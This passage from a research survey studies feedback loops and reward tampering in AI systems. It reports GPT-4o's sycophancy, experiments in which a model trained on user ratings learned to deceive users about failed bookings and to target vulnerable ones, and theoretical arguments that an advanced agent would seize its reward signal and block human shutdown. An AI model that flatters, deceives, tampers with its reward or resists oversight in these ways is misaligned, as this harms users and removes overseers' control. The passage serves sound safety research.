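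Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

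The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Training within each learner still favours defection, because defecting adds ½ to the immediate reward. But the outer process compares whole learners, and it copies one that happens to have been cooperating because that learner scores better than one that has been defecting. Selection between learners therefore lets the benefits of past influence shape later behaviour, even though the reward is unchanged.

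Failure also occurred without selection, in *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. In this test the learner could not see its previous move and usually repeated it. It therefore mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and mostly defected after defecting, which earned −½. Comparing these rewards can make cooperation look as good as defection, although the current move cannot change the previous one. This is a form of self-delusion, as in the puzzle with the prize and the frog.

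Ten of 30 Q-learning runs ended with the learner mostly cooperating. These runs started with one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −½ and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that setup, the learner always learned to defect, so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it, and no longer gains an advantage over its rivals.

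| Training method | Without context swapping | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Almost always passed | No need for it |
| Population-based training | Often failed, most of all in large populations | Failures fell nearly to the ordinary level; up to 20% cooperation remained with 10 learners and an interval of one step |
| Q-learning, special start | 10 of 30 runs mostly cooperated | No run mostly cooperated |

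Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article made readers more interested in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and a selection step every ten rounds, made predictions more accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy to check whether better predictions alone explained the extra change. Population-based training was associated with more change in readers above 60 per cent accuracy, but with less at low accuracy.

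Swapping recommenders between copies of the service did not noticeably reduce the change in readers under population-based training, and without such training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think this is because the copies became different from one another, so a recommender suited to one group of readers was a poor fit for the next. Real groups of users differ from the start, which makes the method hard to apply outside a laboratory. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase the effect on readers, but it cannot show how easily real readers change, because its designers wrote the influence into the rules.

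A company can also act as the outer process. If it tests several versions of a product and keeps the one users rate highest, it may select a version for its effect on users, even if the training of each version took no account of that effect.

### Assistants trained on users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

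OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company published no measurement of how much each change contributed.

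A modest change in the weights given to two signals can reverse which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.15 higher overall. At 60 per cent the two answers tie, and below that training favours flattery.

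OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which compares versions on different groups of users, the small number who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied heavily on approval, so neither could reveal that people were approving of something bad for them. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

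The episode involved a real preference for sycophantic answers, which the repeated-training experiments of Roe and colleagues lacked. It does not show the trait growing over many rounds, because the ratings came from before the release and OpenAI withdrew the model within days.

What might happen if such training continued is the subject of an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings. The conversations were of four kinds:

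| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as drug use | Supporting what the user wanted to do | To encourage harmful behaviour |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
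| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Similar changes occurred in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the decision about trying something harmful clearly involves changing users to get better ratings. The model's advice changed what the user did, which changed the user's later rating. In the political conversations, the model exploited a preference users already had, and in the booking task it exploited their inability to see that the booking had failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for the harmful decision was unrealistic. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and did not produce significantly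 more harm than training on conversations of one or two steps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model will learn to exploit users' weaknesses than that it will learn to create them.

In another version, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate answers. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the team reports that the effect did not depend on these hints. Targeting is also hard to detect, because a test with 1,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 20 of the vulnerable ones, too few to change any average much. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original.

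The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing conventional safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved scores on standard tests. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove problematic conversations before each round. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and more often discouraged users from making them, which the filter was worse at recognising. The ratings still rewarded the result of the strategy that the filter had removed. Decoupled feedback, which scores an action other than the one just taken, is meant to remove that reward.

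The simulation involved no real users, and a language model playing a user may be easier to please than a person. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That result supports the general mechanism in a lower-stakes setting, but it does not establish how many users would reward the more extreme behaviour in the simulation.

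### Models and users confirming each other

A chatbot trained on people's opinions may influence those opinions, and later versions may then learn from the changed opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the AI system their current estimate. The AI system combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent information, although it is partly based on their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then learns from their inflated confidence, and the process repeats.

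Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI system's. One trip from the users to the AI system and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this number is above 1, recycled confidence grows faster than new measurements accumulate, and the users are certain never to reach the true value, whereas below 1 they are certain to reach it eventually. With 100 users, weights above 0.1 on each side are enough to push the number above 1. In the team's numerical simulations, groups converged to the truth when the number was 0.9, and every group settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

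We can't tell from the theorem how wrong that value will be. In this model, the value is a weighted average of the measurements, with most of the weight on the early ones. If 100 users make independent errors, their early average may be close to the truth. The danger is much greater if they share a bias at the start, because the loop then makes them confident in it. The threshold also depends on people giving each source the same weight however large the group becomes, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a large group.

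They also simulated the process with a language model. One hundred agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on a controversial topic from the internet forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round, another copy of the model summarised the group's opinions and presented the summary as expert knowledge. On all four topics, the opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents were told to trust the expert and received no outside evidence that might have changed their minds. Because the same model produced all the opinions and summaries, the convergence may also partly reflect that model's leanings.

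The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morals, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Gradual social changes would probably not coincide with those dates. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. They also tracked the most active 1 per cent of users on six measures of variety. All six suggested a decline after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

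A new version might change what people write without any feedback loop, for example because it suits certain tasks better. The researchers also had no record of whether these users' messages had influenced the new versions. They call their findings early-stage evidence and say they do not know why variety fell when the versions changed. The data are consistent with the lock-in hypothesis but are far from showing that a population has locked in a false belief.

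### Measuring influence with holdout groups

A *randomised holdout* could help to separate a system's influence from other changes. Before launch, the operators randomly choose a group of users who will not receive the system. These users and the rest are alike on average at the start and live through the same news, holidays and fashions, so a later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the system.

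Suppose political articles receive 36 per cent of clicks among readers with a new recommender and 30 per cent in the holdout group, giving an estimated influence of 6 percentage points. If the holdout group contains 2,000 readers and the measure is one click from each, chance would typically move its figure by about 1 point, so it would be unlikely to explain a difference of 6. Operators can estimate *b* in the video example in a similar way, by raising the predictions for randomly chosen videos and measuring how much longer people watch them. A school holiday could distort a comparison between successive rounds of retraining, but here it would affect both the videos with raised predictions and the rest.

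A holdout group can also supply training data that the system's recommendations have not influenced, but only if the system does not reach its members indirectly. Readers who see the recommendations talk to friends who don't, and a driver without a navigation app still gets stuck behind drivers who have one. Researchers can reduce such spillovers by assigning whole towns or groups of friends instead of individuals, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare. What the experiment measures also depends on what the holdout group uses. If it uses last year's version of a chatbot, the experiment measures the effect of the update rather than the effect of using a chatbot at all.

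Randomisation also cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions of its model but did not include a suitable measure of sycophancy. Average results can conceal harm to a small group, as in the experiment in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. A test lasting a few days will miss effects that take months to appear. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies, which have the users and the records, are well placed to run longer randomised experiments. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

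Recommender systems have been tested this way far more than chatbots, and the results conflict. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials that support the idea that recommenders create echo chambers and other studies that do not, and say that systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. In a prominent study of the 2020 US election, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, the change altered what people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but it had no significant effect on their political polarisation.

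Switching a recommender off may not undo its earlier effects on users. Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested switching X's algorithmic feed on and off in a seven-week experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026. Moving users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative, while moving users the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected how warmly people felt towards their own party compared with the other. The asymmetry arose partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the researchers switched it off. A holdout group of existing users would therefore still show some of the system's earlier influence, and comparing it with everyone else would understate the total effect.

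## When an ideal reward maximiser would seize its reward signal

A recommender that makes its readers easier to predict still depends on what they do, but it would not if it could rewrite the record of their clicks. Researchers have studied this extreme case mainly by asking what an ideal agent would do if it always found the action with the highest expected reward. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, such models show whether an incentive to tamper is present. Whether a trained network would pursue that incentive is a separate and much more disputed question.

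### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through this "delusion box", and the agent can program the box to change observations in any way it likes. If the world produces the observation *o*′, the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*′)

where *d* is the program the agent has chosen. At the start, *d* leaves everything unchanged.

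The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run it, but it is useful here because none of its behaviour can be the result of limited intelligence. Ring and Orseau compared four versions that differ in what they maximise:

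| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, between 0 and 1 at each step | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Displays the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays a sequence it can predict |
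| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Does not use it consistently, because the box hides the world |

The agent need not be sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r̄* the average reward it would earn without using the box if there is one. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p* × 1. Ignoring it is worth at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*) × 1. The reward seeker therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

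*p* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

The threshold is 67 per cent when the average honest reward is 0.5, and 91 per cent when it is 0.9. Both figures rest on assumptions that favour honesty, because they suppose that honesty earns a perfect reward in any world without a box and that a failed attempt to use a box earns nothing. An actual agent could switch at a much lower threshold.

For the goal seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real goal takes ten steps and a convincing display of it takes five, a probability of success above 2⁵⁻¹⁰, about 3 per cent, is enough for the goal seeker to prefer the display.

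Ring and Orseau support these "statements" with "arguments" that, as Bill Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), fall short of complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge seeker is the weakest because it covers only an agent that already knows its environment when it plans, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly. The result for the reward seeker is close to true by definition, since nothing can beat a device that guarantees the maximum reward. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker are more interesting because they receive no reward signal and still use the box. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore does not help if the agent judges success by its own observations.

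The reward seeker has an advantage over both of them because it only has to overwrite the reward. It can leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still see the world and plan. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified version of this case, the optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already at the maximum and can fall only if something changes the agent. An ideal wirehead would therefore look after itself very carefully, unlike Olds and Milner's rats or Niven's wireheads, which neglected themselves.

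### Reward as a distorted report

The delusion box changes everything an agent observes. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the model to the reward. An agent takes an action, which leads to some state *s* of the world. A judge looks at the state and gives it a true reward *r*′. The agent receives

*r* = *d*(*r*′)

where the distortion *d* is itself part of the state, so the agent's action can change it. Normally *r* = *r*′. If the agent has altered its sensor to report 1 whatever happens, then *d*(*r*′) = 1 for every *r*′.

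Take an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. Suppose it would win 80 per cent of its games and lose the rest. Honest play then has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and altering the sensor has an expected reward of 1. A reward maximiser alters the sensor. Everitt and Hutter contrast it with a *utility* agent, which assigns values to states of the world:

reward maximiser: choose *a* to maximise Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*r* | *s*) *r*

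utility agent: choose *a* to maximise Σ P(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

The received reward *r* does not appear in the second formula. If the utility agent tampers with the sensor instead of playing and loses the game, its utility is −1, whatever the sensor reports. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward maximiser to a person who would enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which replaces real life with pleasant delusions, and the utility agent to a person who would refuse.

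Someone has to write a utility agent's *u*, which is easy for chess and very hard for an aim such as making people happy. A natural compromise is an agent that starts out uncertain about *u* and learns it from the rewards. Everitt and Hutter show that the simplest version of this agent tampers as readily as a reward maximiser. When it receives a reward of 1, it concludes that its current state must be worth 1, so its expected utility equals its expected reward. Treating reward as evidence about *u* helps only if the agent also allows for the possibility that it has corrupted that evidence. Everitt and Hutter's proposal therefore rules out actions whose predicted rewards do not match what the agent believes about *u*.

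### Where tampering can happen

Neither model distinguishes between the parts of a system that produce the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with *causal influence diagrams*. These are drawings in which each point stands for a decision, a reward or some other fact, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may affect the second. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. A diagram of a typical reinforcement learner contains several routes from action to reward:

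doing the task: action → state of the world → reward

altering the reward function: action → reward function → reward

altering its input: action → sensor → observation → reward

altering the feedback: action → user's feedback → reward function → reward

Everitt and colleagues treat altering the feedback as a way of altering the reward function, since the feedback matters only through the function it trains. To illustrate how the function can be altered, they use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function wrongly gives 1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. If it steps on either of two special squares, it flips one of these values between −1 and 1.

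The optimal reward maximiser sets both weights to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent could also tamper with the feedback without touching any code, by walking around the user to avoid being corrected. In a second version of the grid, the weights are fixed, but the agent can stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The maximiser covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

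An agent that steers by the same camera that supplies its reward has a reason to rewrite the reward function rather than fake the input, because fake diamonds would hide things it may need to see. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the reward comes from a separate sensor, such as an overhead camera that scores a robot with its own onboard camera.

A diagram alone cannot identify tampering, because someone has to specify what the designers intended. An agent may acceptably change what its camera shows by turning its head, but holding a picture in front of the camera changes the link between camera and world beyond what its designers allowed for. On this account, the robotic gripper that placed itself between the camera and an object is the same kind of case as the fake diamonds, which settles the earlier question of whether it counts as wireheading.

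If no chain of arrows in a diagram runs from an action through the reward function to the reward, the agent cannot gain by altering the function, however capable it is. Several proposed remedies rely on this fact. If there is such a chain, the agent may gain by altering the function, depending on the reward values. For example, it has nothing to gain if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

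### What delay does to the calculation

Reinforcement learners usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. Suppose a task pays 1 per step and γ is 0.9. Doing the task for ever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Tampering takes *n* steps, which pay nothing, and then pays 10 per step. It is worth

0.9ⁿ × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 × 0.9ⁿ

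If *n* is 5, that comes to about 59, nearly six times the value of the task. Tampering is still worth more than the task at 21 steps (10.9), but not at 22 (9.8).

| Discount γ | Value of the task | Longest delay at which tampering still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 steps |

An agent that cares only about its next reward would never take even one unrewarded step. This protects against any seizure of the reward signal that needs such a step, but it also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work whose reward comes later.

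The gap between honest and tampered reward also matters. If the task gave a reward of 9.5 per step, tampering would not be worth even one step without reward at γ = 0.9, and would be worth at most five at γ = 0.99. The chance of failure matters too. Suppose the five-step attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise people notice and switch off the reward permanently. Tampering is then worth 59*q*, which beats the original task if *q* is above 17 per cent. A more capable agent would presumably need fewer steps and fail less often, and both changes favour tampering.

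### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

All these calculations assume that the agent already knows tampering would work. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover this for itself. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

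Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box is always right, which removes the usual worry that the designers have chosen the wrong thing to measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two explanations of the reward fit everything that has happened so far:

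- the reward is the number on the box
- the reward is the number the camera reads

The two numbers have always been equal, so past data don't favour either explanation. To tell them apart, the agent could write "1" on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The box explanation predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera explanation predicts 1. Given how the equipment works, the reward will be 1, so the camera explanation is right. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera reads and stop anyone from interfering.

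Cohen's conclusion rests on six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth having.
3. It does not start out regarding the camera explanation as vastly less plausible than the box explanation.
4. Testing the explanations is cheap.
5. With enough possible actions, some plan exists that would secure its reward against all human interference.
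6. An agent that is sufficiently advanced will probably beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win.

The middle three work together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the agent has 10,000 steps ahead of it and receives a reward of 0.6 per step from the box. If the camera explanation is right, tampering could add 0.4 per step, or 4,000 in total. An agent that gives this explanation a probability of 1 per cent expects to gain about 40 from testing it, while giving up one step of work worth 0.6, so it should run the test. With only five steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.02, which is less than the 0.6 it would give up, so it shouldn't. Nor should it run the test with 10,000 steps ahead if the probability is one in a billion.

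### How strong the premises are

Cohen supports the premise about forming hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out early in each game what earns points. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives formal support for part of this by showing that any agent able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. However, that model might not include the cameras and wires that deliver the agent's reward, and an agent can have a good model of the world without using it to work out what its reward depends on.

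Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates the premise of rational planning, and he thinks it could be safe for this reason. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the premise unless developers deliberately avoid building them.

Much depends on the initial plausibility of the camera explanation, which varies from one system to another. For a program that only plays chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is a short hypothesis, while the rival hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on it and people who might be persuaded to change the score. Cohen accepts that a chess program would probably never spend time on the rival hypothesis. But if an agent's job requires it to understand computers and cameras, the camera explanation adds little to what it must already represent.

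AIXI halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so an extra 30 bits, less information than four typed characters, make a hypothesis about a billion times less plausible. For an agent with this kind of prior, the premise could fail because of a very small difference in complexity between the two explanations. Neural networks have no such explicit prior, and nobody can currently calculate which explanation a given network would favour.

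One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent the sheet of paper during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the marking needs its own signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the explanation "the reward is what the camera reads while nobody is pressing the button", which is only slightly more complicated and fits just as well. But he thought that many such measures might eventually make the camera explanation too complicated to consider, and said he would like people to study this.

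Testing is easy for an agent that can move objects around a room, but a chess program can only choose moves. Whether testing is worthwhile also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, and Cohen agrees that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards may have no reason to experiment.

The argument that reward tampering would end in catastrophe depends on the premise that a secure plan exists. When an interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory, Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the edit would bring lasting reward only if the agent also made sure nobody could intervene. The agent would keep adding protection indefinitely, for example against comets, because raising its probability of permanent reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is still an improvement and sacrifices nothing it values.

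This reasoning requires an agent that barely discounts the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward 200 steps away counts for less than a billionth of one available now, so distant risks such as comets are irrelevant to the agent. Cohen also infers that agents unable to take over would mostly leave their reward alone, since they would expect someone to catch them. That inference holds for an agent with a long future to lose, but it is much less convincing for one that is trained in short episodes and has no stake in what happens after the episode ends, because small, temporary tampering can be its best available plan.

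It seems almost true by definition that an agent would beat less capable opponents, but other AI systems might help those opponents. Cohen doubts that this help would save them if the helpers also maximise reward, because the most advanced agent could offer to secure every agent's reward permanently, and the helpers would have no reason to refuse. He thinks two equally capable agents would cooperate in the same way. Helpers that pursue something other than their reward would have a reason to refuse. The argument's best-known critics disagree with it about whether training produces such agents.

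### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in the same year as the paper by Cohen and his co-authors, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers". Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing their task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. Training uses reward to adjust the network, but nothing in that process requires the finished network to represent the reward or have it as a goal.

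A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning. Whether the learner has actually tried an action matters most for these methods, because they can reinforce tampering only after the learner has tampered and received the reward. An ideal planner can work out that tampering would increase its reward and do it at the first opportunity.

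The two-action learner described earlier shows how much difference this makes. Keep the same update rule, with a reward of 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, a step size α of 0.1, and a baseline *b* equal to the average reward. Suppose the policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance that the learner ever tampers is about 1 per cent, so training will almost certainly leave its policy nearly unchanged. But each of the first few successes at tampering would multiply the odds of tampering by about 6, and fewer than ten would make it the usual choice. The incentive is the same throughout, so the outcome depends on whether the learner happens to come across it.

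Cohen replies that the argument does not depend on the word "reward". An agent in an unfamiliar game has to learn its goal from something it observes, such as the score. The argument applies to any agent that treats some observations as evidence about its goal and can also influence those observations. Cohen also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without aiming for it. He sees no real disagreement with Turner about narrow systems. Turner would say that a chess program wants to win, and Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning, but both expect it to keep playing chess.

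For general agents, the two views do differ, and the difference concerns the same gap in the training data. In training, eating the pizza and receiving the reward have always gone together, just like the number on the box and the number the camera reads. Cohen imagines an agent that treats its goal as unknown and uses reward to learn about it. For that agent, the experiment with the sheet of paper is useful. But if training has given a network a settled preference for pizza, the experiment is useless to it, because no result would change that preference. The network may even have a reason to avoid the reward signal if it understands that further training could replace the preference.

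Which of these a training run will produce is an empirical question, and the odds depend on the training method. Some systems learn to predict reward and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Turner's note reasonably leaves these out, since they are designed to select for (predicted) reward. Even so, a predictor trained only on honest behaviour may not predict a high reward for tampering, so the system could miss a plan that an ideal planner would find at once.

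Language models are a hard case for both sides. Their usual training puts them within the scope of Turner's claim, but they have also been trained on a lot of text about programs that cheat, and they can reason about a scoring script they have never touched. The one-in-a-million starting chance could therefore be far too low for a model that can see the code that grades it. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that tampering may not require sophisticated causal reasoning, because competence often comes before understanding. Turner's definition allows for this too, since it counts an agent that reliably picks reward over pizza as a reward optimizer even if nothing inside the agent represents reward.

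It also matters whether the agent is still learning when it gains access to its reward signal. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, a forum post on this dispute, separates the outcomes an agent steers towards from the measure that shapes those outcomes during learning. Once training stops, the agent still steers towards those outcomes, but the measure no longer shapes them. A cleaning robot with fixed weights that overwrites its reward counter gets no reinforcement for doing so, and will do it again only if it was already inclined to. If the robot keeps learning while it works, a single accidental success at any point in its working life can start the same rapid climb as in the two-action example.

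## What trained agents do when they can reach their own reward

Experiments can address part of this dispute by giving an agent a way to alter its reward and recording what it does. An agent that tampers has entered a feedback loop only if the reward it gains makes further tampering more likely.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives an early demonstration of tampering without a self-reinforcing loop. It placed a simplified version of AIXI in a small maze with a dispenser that gave out reward. One tile in the maze modified the agent so that every later observation came with the maximum reward. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, looked for the dispenser until the tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile. After that it did nothing useful, because every action gave the same reward. The agent chose the tile by planning, so the demonstration illustrates the logic of the delusion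 box but can't show whether a network trained by trial and error would do the same.

### A satisfaction signal with a ceiling

One proposed defence is to cap the reward. If tampering can earn only a small amount, an agent should have little reason to abandon its task. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward modelled loosely on needs such as hunger.

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step *t* earns 1 − 0.9*t*/640. A second reward is meant to help the agent along. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door takes the matching need down to zero.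 The agent's overall drive *D* and its need reward are

*D* = *h₁*² + *h₂*² + *h₃*²

reward at step *t* = *Dₜ* − *Dₜ₊₁*

where the *h*s are the three needs. The agent gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises. Over an episode of *n* steps, the values in the middle cancel:

(*D₀* − *D₁*) + (*D₁* − *D₂*) + … + (*Dₙ₋₁* − *Dₙ*) = *D₀* − *Dₙ*

The final drive *Dₙ* cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed *D₀*, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. With discounting, the middle values no longer cancel completely, but the remainder can only lower the total.

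In some runs, an action that normally does nothing set all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns the full 0.75 at once. Each later use only recovers the reward the agent has lost since the previous use because its needs grew. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent is changing the input to its reward function, not the function itself.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps each. A run counted as solving the task if the agent reached the goal in at least 90 per cent of episodes, averaged over the last tenth of training. The table shows how many of the 20 runs in each setting solved the task. "Normalised" means PPO rescaled its learning signal to a standard size within each small batch of experience.

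| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Task reward only | Need reward, no reset | Need reward with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset action and only 2 of 80 did with it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent must use a key to reach a ball in a locked room, the count fell from 20 of 20 to none. The need reward often helped a lot when the agent could not reset it. When the reset was available, agents trained with normalisation did worse than agents with no need reward.

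### Why solving would have paid more

An agent that never solves the task earns at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. It could instead reset them once and then walk to the goal. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting at 0.99 per step. The agent would also keep nearly all of the 0.75.

Metoyer checked this by replaying such solutions on 200 layouts of each task. Even on the least favourable layout, the best of them earned at least 1.46, while the trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. An ideal reward maximiser would therefore press the reset once or twice but would have no incentive to abandon the task. The trained agents fell short because they did not find a policy that would have earned them twice as much reward. In Çağatan and Zhao's Absent Supervisor gridworld,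 by contrast, the shortcut did earn more.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random. In DoorKey they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew fast. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

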